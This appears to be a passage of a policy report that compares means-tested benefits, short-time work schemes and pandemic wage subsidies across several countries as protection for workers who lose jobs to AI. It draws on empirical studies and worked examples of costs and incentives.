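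| Country | Savings they can keep | Time before the first payment | Monthly benefit if they rent | Monthly benefit if they own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £16,000 | 24 months | £393, rising to £567 as savings fall | None |
| Germany | €25,000 | 15 months | €360 | None |
| Australia | All 40,000 | 13 weeks | About A$860 | About A$400 |

In Britain the couple must spend £24,000 of their savings before they can claim. Their maximum benefit is then £1,667, from which the office deducts £1,100 for the partner's pay and £174 for the remaining savings. If they owned their home, the maximum would be £667, and the partner's pay would reduce it to zero however little they had saved. Homeowners can sometimes get help with mortgage interest, but only as a loan.

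In Germany the 42-year-old couple must spend €15,000 of their €40,000 savings before they can claim. They might get a little from the separate housing benefit while they wait, because its savings limit is much higher. Once they qualify, their maximum benefit is €2,012, but all except €348 of the partner's pay is deducted, which leaves €360. The wait depends heavily on age. Two 52-year-olds with the same savings could claim at once, while two 29-year-olds would have to spend €30,000 first. Under the old rules the 42-year-olds would have been eligible from the first month.

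The German couple also cannot spend their savings faster to qualify sooner without risking a penalty. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's leaflet on the reform, *Wichtige Hinweise im Zusammenhang mit der Geltung des Merkblattes SGB II* (2026), lists deliberately reducing savings to get more benefit as a breach of duty, which carries a 30% cut in the standard rate for three months.

The Australian couple wait three months because the savings test delays their claim rather than blocking it. The result would be the same if they had A$200,000 in savings, except for a small deduction for the income those savings are assumed to earn. But the analyst has had no insurance beforehand, and her payment is small from the start.

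Whether the household ever receives anything depends on the partner's pay. Renters in this example would get nothing once the partner took home more than £3,031 a month in Britain or €2,360 in Germany, or earned more than about A$3,060 a fortnight in Australia. If the partner were also an analyst on a similar salary, the household would get nothing in any of the three countries, however long the unemployment lasted.

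### Why the simulated effect is so small

In Dolls and Lay's simulations, minimum income benefits absorb between 1.4% of lost income in the small, gradual shock and 3% in the large, sudden one. The share is higher in the large shock because more people use up their unemployment insurance.

Low payments and partners' earnings limit the share of lost pay that means-tested benefits replace. A German under 50 who loses her job at the start of a two-year shock gets unemployment insurance for one year, so half of her lost pay comes after it runs out. If 30% of people in her position then get the means-tested benefit, as in the simulation, and it replaces a quarter of their old gross pay, it absorbs roughly 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25, or just under 4%, of the group's lost pay. If the jobs never came back, the figure over five years would be 6%. Means-tested benefits would therefore matter more if job losses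 were permanent, but not enough to replace the insurance that had ended.

The share is likely to be lower for the professionals most exposed to AI, because they are more likely than the average employee to have a well-paid partner and savings. The European household survey behind the simulations records income from savings but not the savings themselves, so researchers can apply a savings test only roughly. Germany's test is also stricter now than under the 2020 rules that Dolls and Lay used. Some eligible households also do not claim, including about a third of those entitled to the main minimum income in France.

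Means-tested benefits that replace only a small share of the total income loss can provide most of a poor household's income. Eichhorst and colleagues found that countries whose insurance and minimum income schemes together cover more of the unemployed have markedly lower poverty rates. In their regressions, poverty also rose less after recessions in Nordic and continental countries than in post-socialist ones. They had few observations and treat the results as tendencies, and the regressions do not separate the effect of minimum income schemes from that of the rest of the welfare state.

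### Cheap and open to everyone, but late

Means testing costs less than paying everyone who loses a job. Paying the British single rate to a million displaced workers would cost about £5.1 billion a year. If income and savings tests excluded 70% of them, as they did in the simulation for Germans whose insurance had run out, the cost would fall to £1.5 billion, and the money would go to households with little else to live on.

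Claimants do not have to prove that they lost a job, so graduates and freelancers can qualify by showing their income and savings. This is the strongest argument for means-tested support in a wave of AI job losses, but it holds only if the rules allow these groups to qualify. Britain's earnings assumption for freelancers and Spain's rule on independent living exclude some of them.

The main drawback for displaced professionals is delay. The British couple in the example would get their first payment two years after the analyst's insurance ended. By then they would have spent 60% of their savings, money that might otherwise have paid for retraining or a move to another city. Green members of the German Bundestag objected to the 2026 reform on similar grounds, arguing that people should not have to use up most of their savings at once and slide permanently down the social scale. They also asked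 why younger claimants should have to spend more than older ones.

The German government wanted to direct support to people in need and get them into work faster. There is a fair case for that, since the taxpayers who fund the benefit often have less than €40,000 themselves. A household that dips into its savings during a temporary downturn can rebuild them later, but it may never do so if the old salary is gone for good. In that case, a grace period would give the analyst time to change occupation before her savings ran out. Australia's 13-week wait is a cheaper compromise than Germany's old 12 months, though its low payments do little to slow the loss of savings.

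The taper also reduces what the partner gains from working. A British partner on the basic tax rate keeps 72p of an extra £1 after income tax and National Insurance, but the household's benefit then falls by 55% of that, leaving 32p. In Australia, a partner earning between about A$45,000 and A$70,500 a year loses 32 cents of each extra dollar to tax and the health levy and another 60 cents through the taper, so the couple keep about 8 cents. In Germany, a partner earning more than €1,200 a month before tax gains nothing from a pay rise until the household no longer receives any benefit.

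If the partner gave up work altogether, the German couple in the example would lose more, but still only €348 a month. Once their savings are down to the allowance, they have €2,360 a month with the partner working full time and would have €2,012 if neither worked. Someone who refused suitable work could lose the whole standard rate for up to two months, and partners have other reasons to keep a job, such as pension rights and the fear of not finding another. But the small gain from working matters more when one salary has disappeared for good and the household needs the other to grow.

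During the pandemic, Australia raised the partner income cut-off for JobSeeker payments to A$3,068 a fortnight for six months from 30 March 2020, according to *Relaxing the Partner Income Test for JobSeeker Payments* (RDAFCW, 2020), a notice from a regional development body. The increase, from about A$1,860, came from cutting the taper on a partner's pay from 60 to 25 cents in the dollar. Britain raised Universal Credit payments in 2020 but kept its £16,000 savings limit. A lower taper on the partner's pay would help two-earner households that lose a job to AI and improve the partner's incentive to work, but the extra money would go to couples who still have one full salary, and the cost would continue for as long as the jobs stayed lost.

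## Short-time work

Unemployment insurance and means-tested benefits start once a job has gone. Short-time work starts earlier, when a firm has too little work for its staff and cuts their hours instead of laying them off. Employees do not have to spend their savings or look for other work, but the employer has to apply in all the schemes that Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre describe in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* (2022).

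### How a scheme works

Germany has one of the oldest schemes. Suppose a design agency there loses half its orders. It first has to use up milder options, such as the overtime its staff have saved in working-time accounts. It then agrees the cut in hours with its works council (the elected staff representatives), or with each employee if it has none, and notifies the employment agency. *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, lists the main conditions. The loss of work must be temporary, unavoidable and due to economic causes. It must also cost at least a third of the staff more than 10% of their gross pay in the month concerned. A self-contained department can pass the one-third test by itself, which would matter if AI took work from only one department.

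The firm pays wages for the hours worked, pays out the state's allowance and claims the allowance back each month. An employee who earned €4,000 a month and took home about €2,600 would earn €2,000 on half her hours, or about €1,500 after tax. The state would replace 60% of the €1,100 she lost in take-home pay (67% for parents), leaving her with about €2,160, or 83% of her old take-home pay. If her hours fell to zero, she would get 60% of her old take-home pay, the same as on unemployment insurance.

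The firm still pays social contributions on 80% of the lost gross pay, including the share that employees normally pay themselves. For this employee that comes to about €640 a month, nearly a third of the wages the firm saves. Unemployment insurance contributions fund the allowance.

Payments stop when the work returns, when the employee receives notice, or after 12 months. A firm that has gone three months without support can start a new period. As with German unemployment insurance, pay above €8,450 a month does not count towards the allowance. A lawyer on €12,000 a month whose hours fall by a quarter still earns €9,000, so she gets no allowance.

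### Six national designs

The table gives the main rules in 2026, with amounts rounded.

| Country | Test | Worker receives | Employer pays | Maximum duration | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Temporary, unavoidable loss of work; a third of staff lose over 10% of pay | 60% of lost net pay, 67% with children | Social contributions on most of the lost pay | 12 months, or 24 until the end of 2026 | No duty |
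| France | Downturn, supply problems, disaster or restructuring | 60% of gross pay for lost hours | About two-fifths of the allowance | 3 months at a time, 6 in any 12 | No duty in the basic scheme |
| Italy | Temporary shock, company crisis or reorganisation | 80% of lost pay, up to about €1,400 a month | Usually 9% of the lost pay, rising to 15% with long use | 12 months for a crisis, 24 for a reorganisation | Duty in the scheme for crises and reorganisations |
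| Spain | Temporary economic, technical, organisational or production reasons | 70% of earnings at first, up to a ceiling | Its own social contributions | As long as the cause lasts, within the worker's benefit entitlement | Discount on contributions for firms that train |
| Japan | Output or sales down at least 10% on a year earlier | At least 60% of average pay | A third of the allowance in small firms, half in large ones, and anything above a daily cap | 100 days in a year, 150 in three years | Lower subsidy after 30 days if staff train too little |
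| United States (about half the states) | Hours cut by 10% to 60% instead of layoffs | The same percentage of the weekly unemployment benefit | Usually a higher unemployment tax later | Usually up to a year | Allowed, no duty |

Countries accept different reasons for short-time work support. A Japanese firm whose sales are growing does not qualify, even if its staff have less work. Spain accepts technical reasons, including changes in the tools a firm uses, provided that the effect is temporary. France and Italy accept restructuring. French firms that signed a special long-term agreement by February 2026 can get support for up to 18 months, in return for commitments to keep and train staff.

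Ceilings again reduce the protection of well-paid staff. An Italian analyst on €4,000 a month who stops work completely gets about €1,400, or 35% of her pay, despite the 80% rate. The Californian analyst from the unemployment insurance example, who earns $2,885 a week, would lose $1,154 a week if her firm cut her hours by 40%. She would get 40% of the state's maximum weekly benefit, or $180, which replaces 16% of the loss. American firms have also made little use of the programmes, even in spring 2020, when European take-up reached record levels.

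### Italy after 2008

Firms in trouble are the ones that apply for short-time work, so comparing them with firms that don't use it would be misleading. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, used Italy's eligibility rules to avoid this problem. Italy's main recession scheme was open only to firms that had averaged more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees in the previous six months. Firms also needed the right administrative code, which the social security office assigned when they registered, under rules dating from the 1970s. As a result, two electrical installers in the same narrow industry could have different codes, and only one had access.

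Giupponi and Landais studied Italian firms with 5 to 25 employees. They compared firms just above the 15-employee size limit with firms just below it, both among firms with an eligible code and among firms without one. The difference between the two gaps gives the effect of access to short-time work. Italian dismissal law also becomes stricter at 15 employees, but this applies whether or not a firm has an eligible code, so it cancels out. The groups followed the same trends before 2008.

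The scheme replaced about 80% of lost pay up to a ceiling, usually for 12 months, and charged the firm only 3% to 4.5% of the subsidy. Firms had to explain their economic need and submit a recovery plan, but the ministry approved 99.99% of applications, so in practice firms decided for themselves whether they qualified.

Firms that used the scheme had about 40% lower hours per employee and about 45% more employees than similar firms without access, whose headcount fell more sharply in the recession. Total hours were therefore about 12% lower (0.60 × 1.46), so the subsidy mostly spread a smaller amount of work over many more people. Hourly wages did not change. Most of the employment effect came from fewer departures, and it was confined to permanent contracts. The number of fixed-term employees fell by about 31%.

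Firms short of cash were more likely to apply to the Italian scheme, which raised their chance of surviving the next year by about 17%. It had no clear effect on firms with more cash. Without such support, firms short of cash may lay off people they would want back in a year because they cannot pay them in the meantime. Italian firms also find it hard to negotiate lower wages or shorter contracted hours. In a short slump, then, the scheme saved jobs that were worth keeping.

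But the Italian slump lasted longer than firms expected, because the euro crisis brought a second recession after the shock of 2008 and 2009. Firms in the least productive quarter before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use short-time work as those in the most productive quarter. Among the least productive firms, measured by output per hour, the cut in hours hardly affected headcount. In the most productive quarter, each 1% cut in hours went with about 4% more employees, although that estimate is imprecise.

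Giupponi and Landais also followed individual workers and found that, two years after workers went onto the scheme, their combined earnings and benefits were only 65% to 70% of the earlier level. Workers in low-productivity firms had no better employment or income after three years than similar workers who had been laid off at the start. Workers in high-productivity firms did much better than laid-off workers. The comparisons match workers on age, pay, job and work history, but firms did not choose at random whom to put on short hours, so this evidence is weaker than the results for firms.

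Short-time work also affected firms that did not use it. Across more than 600 local labour markets, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of workers on the scheme reduced employment in ineligible firms by 0.94%, mainly because they hired less. Other firms lost about 0.03 jobs for each job the scheme saved. Local productivity growth also fell by roughly 2%.

To estimate the national effect, Giupponi and Landais calibrated a model of the Italian labour market to these results. In the model, unemployment during the recession would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without the scheme, and productivity about 2% higher. The scheme raised employment in low-productivity firms by almost half and reduced it in high-productivity firms by about 10%. The direction of the productivity effect is better established than its size. In the local estimate, one extra worker in a hundred on short-time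 work lowers productivity about as much as the entire programme does in the model, yet almost 5% of the Italian workforce was on some form of short-time work in 2013.

### Other evidence from recessions

Kopp and Siegenthaler studied Swiss firms in the same recession by comparing approved applicants with rejected ones. Some cantons were stricter than others for reasons unrelated to the firms, which makes the rejected applicants a reasonable comparison group. The scheme prevented many dismissals and reduced long-term unemployment. According to Giupponi and colleagues, who summarise the work, the savings in unemployment benefits covered the scheme's cost. In Italy, each euro that workers received cost the government about €1.40 once firms' and workers' responses are included, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.50 for each extra dollar of unemployment insurance.

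Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux found similar gains in France. They separated the scheme's effect from that of the crisis by using differences in how quickly local offices processed applications and in whether nearby firms had used the scheme before. The scheme saved jobs in firms whose revenue had fallen sharply. Where revenue had fallen less, firms reduced hours without saving jobs, so public money was spent on jobs that would have survived anyway, which economists call deadweight.

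Both studies cover 2008 and 2009, when relatively few firms took part. In 2020 governments opened their schemes to nearly everyone, which left few comparable firms outside. A Danish study by Bennedsen and colleagues therefore asked firms what they would have done without aid, and concluded that support had preserved jobs at the start of the pandemic. Across countries, each additional worker on short-time work was associated with 0.27 fewer people out of work during the COVID recession. This is only a correlation. Many participants had also lost only part of their hours, so the figure does not mean that the other 73% of the support was wasted. Still, wider use probably brings smaller gains. Hertweck's *Extension of Short-Time Work Schemes During the Great Recession* found that short-time work did less to hold down unemployment in OECD countries as take-up rose.

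The length of a shock affects how well short-time work protects earnings. Three years after workers in and around Nuremberg, Germany, went onto short-time work in the 2008 recession, their earnings had fully recovered. Italian workers still earned 30% less than before, and their earnings were approaching those of people who had become unemployed. Giupponi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Italy's longer recession.

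### Longer maximum durations

Governments often respond to a long slump by extending short-time work. Germany has done so repeatedly since 2008 by government ordinance, so each extension is a discretionary measure.

*Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of one such decision. In December 2012 the German government unexpectedly raised the maximum duration of short-time work from 6 to 12 months. Firms that had started in June 2012 or later could benefit from the extension, but those that had started just before June had already used up their 6 months. The paper compares workers at firms on either side of this cut-off.

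A year after short-time work began, workers in firms with the longer limit were 0.3 percentage points less likely to be out of work, with a standard error of one point. The estimate is close to zero, but the true effect could be a reduction of around two points. These workers were also slightly more likely to be with their original firm, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The extension had a larger effect on pay. Over four years, wages in firms with the longer limit grew up to 5.9 percentage points more than in the others. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the firms that ran out of support kept their staff by holding down wages, so the extra months worked mainly as a wage subsidy. This may be why their results differ from those for Italy, where wages are harder to adjust locally.

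German firms that used up their entitlement to short-time work, whenever that happened, lost more staff once support ended. Most of those who left went straight to another employer, even where unemployment was high. Only about 6% of firms reached the limit between 2009 and 2018, according to Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter (2026), in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, a statement by Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB).

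Fitzenberger and colleagues accept that the result is harder to apply to the present downturn because the German economy recovered quickly after 2012. They nevertheless opposed the government's decision to keep the maximum at 24 months throughout 2026. They argue that German industry faces lasting competition from China and high energy costs, and that longer support delays workers' moves to growing firms. The government had argued in its draft that without the extension, trained staff would become unemployed and firms would have to recruit and train again when work returned. Fitzenberger and colleagues reply that the government is assuming the work will return.

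The government went ahead with the extension. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025), an instruction to employment offices, requires firms to demonstrate the loss of work again before they continue short-time work. Under the present ordinance, the 12-month limit returns on 1 January 2027, even for firms that have not used up their 24 months.

Swiss law makes the problem worse. According to an official notice, *Verlängerung der Höchstbezugsdauer von Kurzarbeitsentschädigung um sechs Monate* (2025), the government could renew its extension of the maximum benefit period from 12 to 18 months only if it forecast no recovery in the labour market over the following year. The extra months are therefore available when the shock looks most persistent, which is when the Italian results suggest that short-time work does least good. Such a rule has a humane rationale,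 because laid-off workers have fewer jobs to go to when no recovery is in sight.

### Why subsidise jobs at all?

Stiepelmann (2026), in the Cleveland Fed working paper *Optimal Short-Time Work Policy in Recessions*, argues on theoretical grounds that short-time work offsets the excessive incentive for layoffs created by unemployment insurance. The incentive is excessive because the firm and the worker do not take account of what the benefit costs everyone else.

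A simplified example shows how. Suppose that in a slump an employee's work is worth y = €1,800 a month, her time outside the job is worth z = €500 to her, and unemployment insurance pays b = €1,500. Ending the job destroys €1,300 of value a month. But together the employee and the firm compare €1,800 from continuing with €2,000 from a layoff, so they part. A subsidy of just over €200 would have kept the job and saved the insurance fund €1,500. In general the subsidy needed is

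s = z + b − y

The subsidy needed is less than b, the benefit it saves, only if y is greater than z. If software reduces the value of the employee's work to €300 a month, the subsidy needed rises to €1,700, which is more than the benefit. The job is no longer worth keeping, so the fund does better to pay her unemployment insurance while she looks for another.

The example ignores future output. If y will recover in six months, the job is worth more than its present output, and a larger subsidy may be justified. Stiepelmann's full model also includes flexible hours, wage bargaining and workers who dislike risk. It implies that in recessions governments should raise short-time benefits but tighten eligibility, whereas in practice they usually raise benefits and relax eligibility. Combining unemployment insurance with a well-designed short-time scheme costs the government less than unemployment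 insurance alone.

A layoff tax, which a firm pays when it dismisses someone, could correct the same distortion. *Carrots or Sticks?* (Stiepelmann and Weber, 2026) compares the two policies. Unlike short-time work, the tax does not encourage firms to cut hours, but it cannot stop layoffs at firms that have run out of money. In the paper's model of the American economy, short-time work is the better choice if at least 27.5% of firms are financially constrained. Combining the two can be better still when there are enough constrained and unconstrained firms.

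By this reasoning, short-time work is a poor match for a profitable company that replaces its accounts department with software, because the company can afford to keep those staff but chooses not to. A layoff tax might influence that choice, but, as in Fofanah's simulation, it would not stop AI from filling openings that would otherwise go to people looking for work.

*The Welfare Implications of Job Retention Schemes* (Bluedorn, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that such schemes were associated with fewer job separations in EU data from 2003 to 2018, especially among less productive workers. It also simulates a scheme for the United Kingdom during the financial and euro crises, which would have cut unemployment by nearly one percentage point. The average welfare gain would have been equivalent to a permanent 0.06% rise in consumption, with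 low-income workers gaining more than twice as much as the median worker.

Short-time work helps people avoid unemployment and a costly change of job. If AI has removed the job for good, short-time work can only postpone that change, so much of the benefit would disappear.

### When the work does not come back

To get short-time work support, an employer has to apply, show a temporary loss of work and want the worker back. A bank that moves most of its customer support to an AI system has not lost work under the German rules, because the software is doing it and the bank could have avoided the change. If the bank's sales are growing, it would also fail the sales test in Japan. In Spain or Italy its reason might be acceptable if it presented the change as a reorganisation, but it would still have to intend to employ the staff afterwards.

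The bank also has little reason to apply. Keeping a German employee who earns €4,000 a month on zero hours would cost it about €1,270 a month in social contributions, or some €15,000 over a year. Severance pay at the customary half a month's salary per year of service would be €16,000 for someone with eight years. If the bank dismissed her after the year on short-time work, it would pay both. A higher state subsidy could reduce the cost of the contributions, but the bank would still have no work for her.

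Pay cuts like those that kept German workers employed after 2012 are also unlikely to save her job. They can help when orders fall by a fifth for a year, but they cannot do much if an AI system handles the same calls for a small fraction of her wage.

The scheme is more likely to attract firms whose customers have adopted AI. A translation agency whose clients now use software has fewer orders, too little cash and staff it would like to keep, so it has good reason to apply. It can show a loss of work, and nobody can prove when it applies that the loss is permanent. Fitzenberger and colleagues note that the nature of a shock becomes clear only afterwards. Italian firms misjudged theirs in 2009. If the agency's clients never return, its translators may spend a year or more on reduced hours while they still have savings and their skills are losing value, and then look for work at the same time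 as everyone else in the trade.

If AI removed thousands of similar jobs at once, there would be an argument for letting workers wait on reduced hours. The usual objection to short-time work, that it keeps workers away from better jobs, would be weaker because many of those jobs would not exist. So would Fitzenberger and colleagues' point that Germany's shortage of skilled labour would let qualified people find new jobs quickly once the economy picked up. As with longer unemployment benefits, it would matter less if some people were not searching, and those on reduced hours would have more money than if they were unemployed and a current employer on their CV. Giupponi and colleagues find that during downturns both short-time work and unemployment insurance reduce competition among jobseekers for the same vacancies.

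This justifies short-time work for months rather than years, because workers who will need another occupation lose time they could spend training for it. Short-time work also depends on employers being willing to keep them, which raises the problem of the bank again.

Short-time work suits firms that expect to need the same people for different tasks. An insurer might introduce software that reads claims, leaving 40 clerks with half their work. If the insurer needs six months to train 25 of them to investigate disputed claims and advise customers, reduced hours would give it the time, and the allowance would cover part of the pay. The other 15 could look for jobs while still employed. The insurer might meet the condition that the loss of work be temporary, since the 25 would have full-time work again after training.

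The economy ministry of the German state of Saxony (Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft) likewise welcomed the extension of short-time work benefits to 24 months as time for training, and named AI among the reasons. The federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) found the extension understandable in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), but wanted firms to use it more for training.

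Experience gives little reason to expect firms to train workers on short-time work unprompted. Fitzenberger and colleagues report that in the summer and autumn of 2020, only 5% of German employees on short-time work, and 10% of the firms using it, used the lost hours for vocational training. From 2022 to mid-2024 the state refunded part of firms' social contributions if they trained staff, but few took up the offer. Firms may have little interest in teaching skills that workers can take to another employer, and courses are hard to plan when hours change from month to month.

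Fitzenberger and colleagues propose requiring training after about six months, charging firms more the longer they stay on the scheme, and encouraging employees to change employer. Firms that used the scheme heavily would repay some of the money in better times. Spain already combines training with incentives to move, though there is no sound evidence yet on whether that works. Rising charges seem the most promising of these ideas for an AI shock, because they make the employer reveal whether it expects to need its staff. The insurer would probably pay for its 25 future investigators, and the translation agency would have to decide sooner whether to keep its staff. But a firm with good prospects and little cash might be unable to pay, so repayment after the recovery would suit it better than a higher fee during the slump.

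These changes would not help people the firm has not hired. In Germany during the pandemic, people on short-time work tended to have higher incomes and more savings or a working partner to fall back on, while unemployment insurance protected more young and less educated workers. A firm that has cut its accountants' hours is unlikely to recruit a trainee, and it can let a temporary assistant's contract expire at almost no cost, as Italian firms did. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the evidence so far suggests, the scheme could protect established staff while leaving graduates with even fewer openings.

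## Wage subsidies

A wage subsidy, unlike short-time work, covers hours that people actually work, so a government can use it to protect existing jobs or encourage new ones. Retention subsidies pay firms for staff they already employ. Hiring subsidies pay them for recruits, usually for a limited time and often only if the recruit is young or has been out of work.

Both types reduce the employer's cost of labour. Suppose an employee earns €3,300 a month before tax and her employer adds €700 in social contributions, so she costs the firm €4,000. If her work brings in €3,500, the firm loses €500 a month by keeping her. A monthly subsidy of €1,000 reduces her cost to €3,000 and makes her worth keeping. But the firm would also collect €1,000 for a colleague on the same pay whose work brings in €5,000, even though his job was not at risk. The government cannot see what each employee's work is worth,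 so it needs another sign that jobs are at risk.

### Why few countries have a standing scheme

In short-time work schemes, the hours a firm loses show roughly how much help it needs. Retention subsidies have no such built-in measure. With a permanent subsidy for every job, the state would pay part of the national wage bill, mostly for jobs that were safe. Governments have therefore tended to introduce broad retention subsidies by special decision in an emergency and to end them the same way.

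To make a wage subsidy automatic, a country would need a permanent law, a regular measure of each firm's loss, and a subsidy rate that rose and fell with that measure. Canada came close in July 2020, when it set the basic rate at 1.2 times the percentage fall in a firm's revenue, up to 60% of eligible pay. A firm that had lost 20% of its revenue received 24% of eligible pay, and the rate fell as its sales recovered. Firms that qualified for Australia's JobKeeper subsidy kept it for the first six months even if their revenue recovered. The Australian Treasury's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023) concluded that a design closer to an automatic stabiliser could have cost less and worked as well.

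A sliding subsidy rate discourages firms from recovering. If a Canadian firm's eligible wages equalled 40% of its normal revenue, each extra dollar of sales cost it 48 cents of subsidy (1.2 × 0.40). A fixed threshold can also discourage recovery, because a firm that sells slightly too much loses the whole payment.

Applying the rule also requires current data. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 7—Canada Emergency Wage Subsidy* (2021), the tax agency paid quickly but lacked the up-to-date earnings and tax information it needed to assess applications efficiently.

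### Five pandemic schemes

| Scheme | Test for the firm | Payment | Link to actual wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobKeeper, Australia | Turnover down 30%, or expected to be; 50% for firms above A$1 billion | A$1,500 a fortnight per worker, later two lower rates | None at first, but employers had to pass on at least the full payment |
| Canada Emergency Wage Subsidy | Revenue down 15% in March 2020, 30% from April to June, any fall from July | 75% of pay up to C$847 a week, then a rate that followed the revenue loss | Proportional, up to a ceiling |
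| NOW, Netherlands | Expected turnover down at least 20% over three months | Up to 90% of the wage bill, depending on the turnover lost | Proportional, up to a ceiling |
| Wage subsidy, New Zealand | Revenue down 30%, later 40% | NZ$585.80 a week for 20 hours or more, NZ$350 for fewer, in a lump sum | Two flat rates |
| Paycheck Protection Program, United States | Under 500 employees in most industries, and a declaration that COVID-19 had affected the firm | A loan of up to ten weeks' payroll costs, which the government forgave if the firm met conditions | Counted pay up to $100,000 a year |

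The flat rates were simple to pay but often matched individual wages poorly. About 11% of JobKeeper recipients got more than their usual pay, while the payment covered only 47% of what a median full-time employee earned. Someone earning twice the median would have had less than a quarter of their pay covered. The Canadian scheme replaced 75% of the first C$1,129 of weekly pay, so it covered 37.5% for an analyst earning C$2,258 a week. Of the five schemes, the Dutch one was the most generous to well-paid staff.

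American firms had to do little to show that they needed a Paycheck Protection Program loan. To have the loan forgiven, they mainly had to spend at least 60% of it on payroll, keep the same number of staff and avoid cutting anyone's pay by more than a quarter. Congress loosened the conditions in June 2020, after most loans had gone out, and firms were exempt from the staffing rule if they could show that pandemic restrictions had made it impractical.

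### What it cost to save a job

JobKeeper covered casual employees, who have no guaranteed hours or paid leave, only if they had worked for their employer for at least 12 months. In *How Many Jobs Did JobKeeper Keep?*, a study for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Bishop and Day (2020) used this cut-off to measure the scheme's effect, comparing casuals with 12 to 23 months' service and those with 6 to 10 months', before and after the scheme began. After adjusting for eligible workers who did not receive the payment, they found that JobKeeper raised a recipient's chance of staying in work by about 20 percentage points between April and July 2020, so about four in five recipients would have kept their jobs without it.

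The cost per job saved follows from that share. If s is the subsidy per supported job and d is deadweight, the share of those jobs that would have survived anyway, then

cost per job saved = s / (1 − d)

JobKeeper paid A$1,500 for each of 13 fortnights in its first phase, so s was A$19,500. With d at 0.8, each saved job cost A$97,500. Bishop and Day get almost the same figure, A$100,000, by dividing A$70 billion of spending by 700,000 saved jobs. A median full-time employee earned about A$41,000 in those six months, so the state paid more than twice that for each job it saved. With the same payment per worker, each saved job would have cost A$39,000 if d had been 0.5 and A$195,000 if it had been 0.9.

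These estimates assume that permanent staff were as likely to lose their jobs as casuals with a year or two of service. If firms would have kept more of their permanent staff, Bishop and Day's cost estimate is too low. Watson, Tervala and Sainsbury (2022), in *The JobKeeper Payment*, used employer-level records and estimated a much lower cost of A$112,819 for each job kept for a full year. The evaluation for the Australian Treasury gives a range of 300,000 to 800,000 jobs saved. If the number was 300,000, the first phase would have cost about A$233,000 per job. The evaluation also reports that A$8.9 billion went to established firms whose turnover rose.

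A study by the e61 Institute, an Australian research group, found that 45% of the jobs JobKeeper covered had ended by March 2023, according to *JobKeeper seen to tether*, an article on the trade site HR Career. Workers outside the scheme had stayed with their employers at a similar rate. This doesn't contradict Bishop and Day, who measured the first four months, but it suggests that many of the jobs the scheme protected were no more likely to last than others.

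The American loans are harder to evaluate, because 94% of eligible firms took one. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records to compare firms with 401 to 500 employees, which could generally borrow, with firms of 501 to 600, which generally could not. Employment fell similarly in both groups until the loans began. A month later it had fallen by about 4% less in the smaller firms, but by September the gap had closed. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the paper compared early borrowers with later ones. Five weeks after a loan, employment was about 12% higher, and roughly two-thirds of that came from firms that would otherwise have shut, at least for a time.

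If the Paycheck Protection Program loans had the same effect on all firms as on those near the size limit, they saved 1.98 million job-years (a job-year is one worker employed for a year). The program lent $510 billion in 2020, so each job-year cost about $258,000. Assuming the larger effect for small firms, the cost is $169,000. *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022), by the same team, puts the cost per job-year at 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. Between 23% and 34% of the money went to wages that workers would otherwise have lost, and most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. About three-quarters of the total benefit reached the richest fifth of households.

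The loans were loosely targeted largely because they had to go out quickly. The United States had no system for checking small firms' losses, so Congress had banks hand out the loans, and Autor and colleagues think stricter targeting would have slowed the aid and saved fewer jobs. In 2021 Congress did limit second loans to firms with large revenue losses, but these loans had no detectable effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way.

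Canada's changing rules allow a more direct test of the effect of a higher subsidy. In July and August 2020, firms whose revenue had fallen by 30% or more could keep the old 75% rate, while firms just below that threshold got a much lower one. *The Employment Effects of a Pandemic Wage Subsidy* (Smart, Kronberg and colleagues, 2023) compared firms on either side. The higher rate reduced job losses by about 4%, implying that a 1% fall in labour costs raises employment by 0.11%. On that basis, each job saved for four weeks cost C$15,602, against average pay of C$4,545.

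More firms than expected reported losses just over the 30% line, so some had probably adjusted their figures. Smart and colleagues tested whether this affected the results, for example by leaving out firms close to the line. In the 2025 version, Smart, Kronberg and colleagues estimate an employment response of 0.05 to 0.22 and still find a cost of more than C$185,000 a year per job. Figures from September 2020 also suggest a small response. The average subsidy rate fell by 45% that month, while the number of supported employees fell by only 4.2%, according to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options.

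Wage subsidies had some benefits despite their high cost per job saved. Canadian firms on the higher rate were less likely to close in 2021, and the extra subsidy did not raise their profits or dividends. Annual payroll per employee rose by about 60% of the extra money. That is a better outcome for workers than the American estimates, although Autor and colleagues infer the owners' share from the small effect on employment, whereas Smart and colleagues looked at company accounts. Wage subsidies also supported incomes while shops and offices had to close. However, they were an expensive way to keep particular people in particular jobs in all three countries.

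*The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* (Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, 2021) found that each job saved by French short-time work in the 2008–2009 recession cost little compared with other employment policies. The cost was low because firms with enough work have no lost hours to claim for, whereas a general wage subsidy pays them too. Suppose ten firms each pay €30,000 a month in wages, and one has lost half its work. A 50% subsidy for all ten costs €150,000 a month, while an allowance of 60% of the pay for lost hours costs €9,000. If either policy saves five jobs, each job costs €30,000 a month under the subsidy and €1,800 under short-time work.

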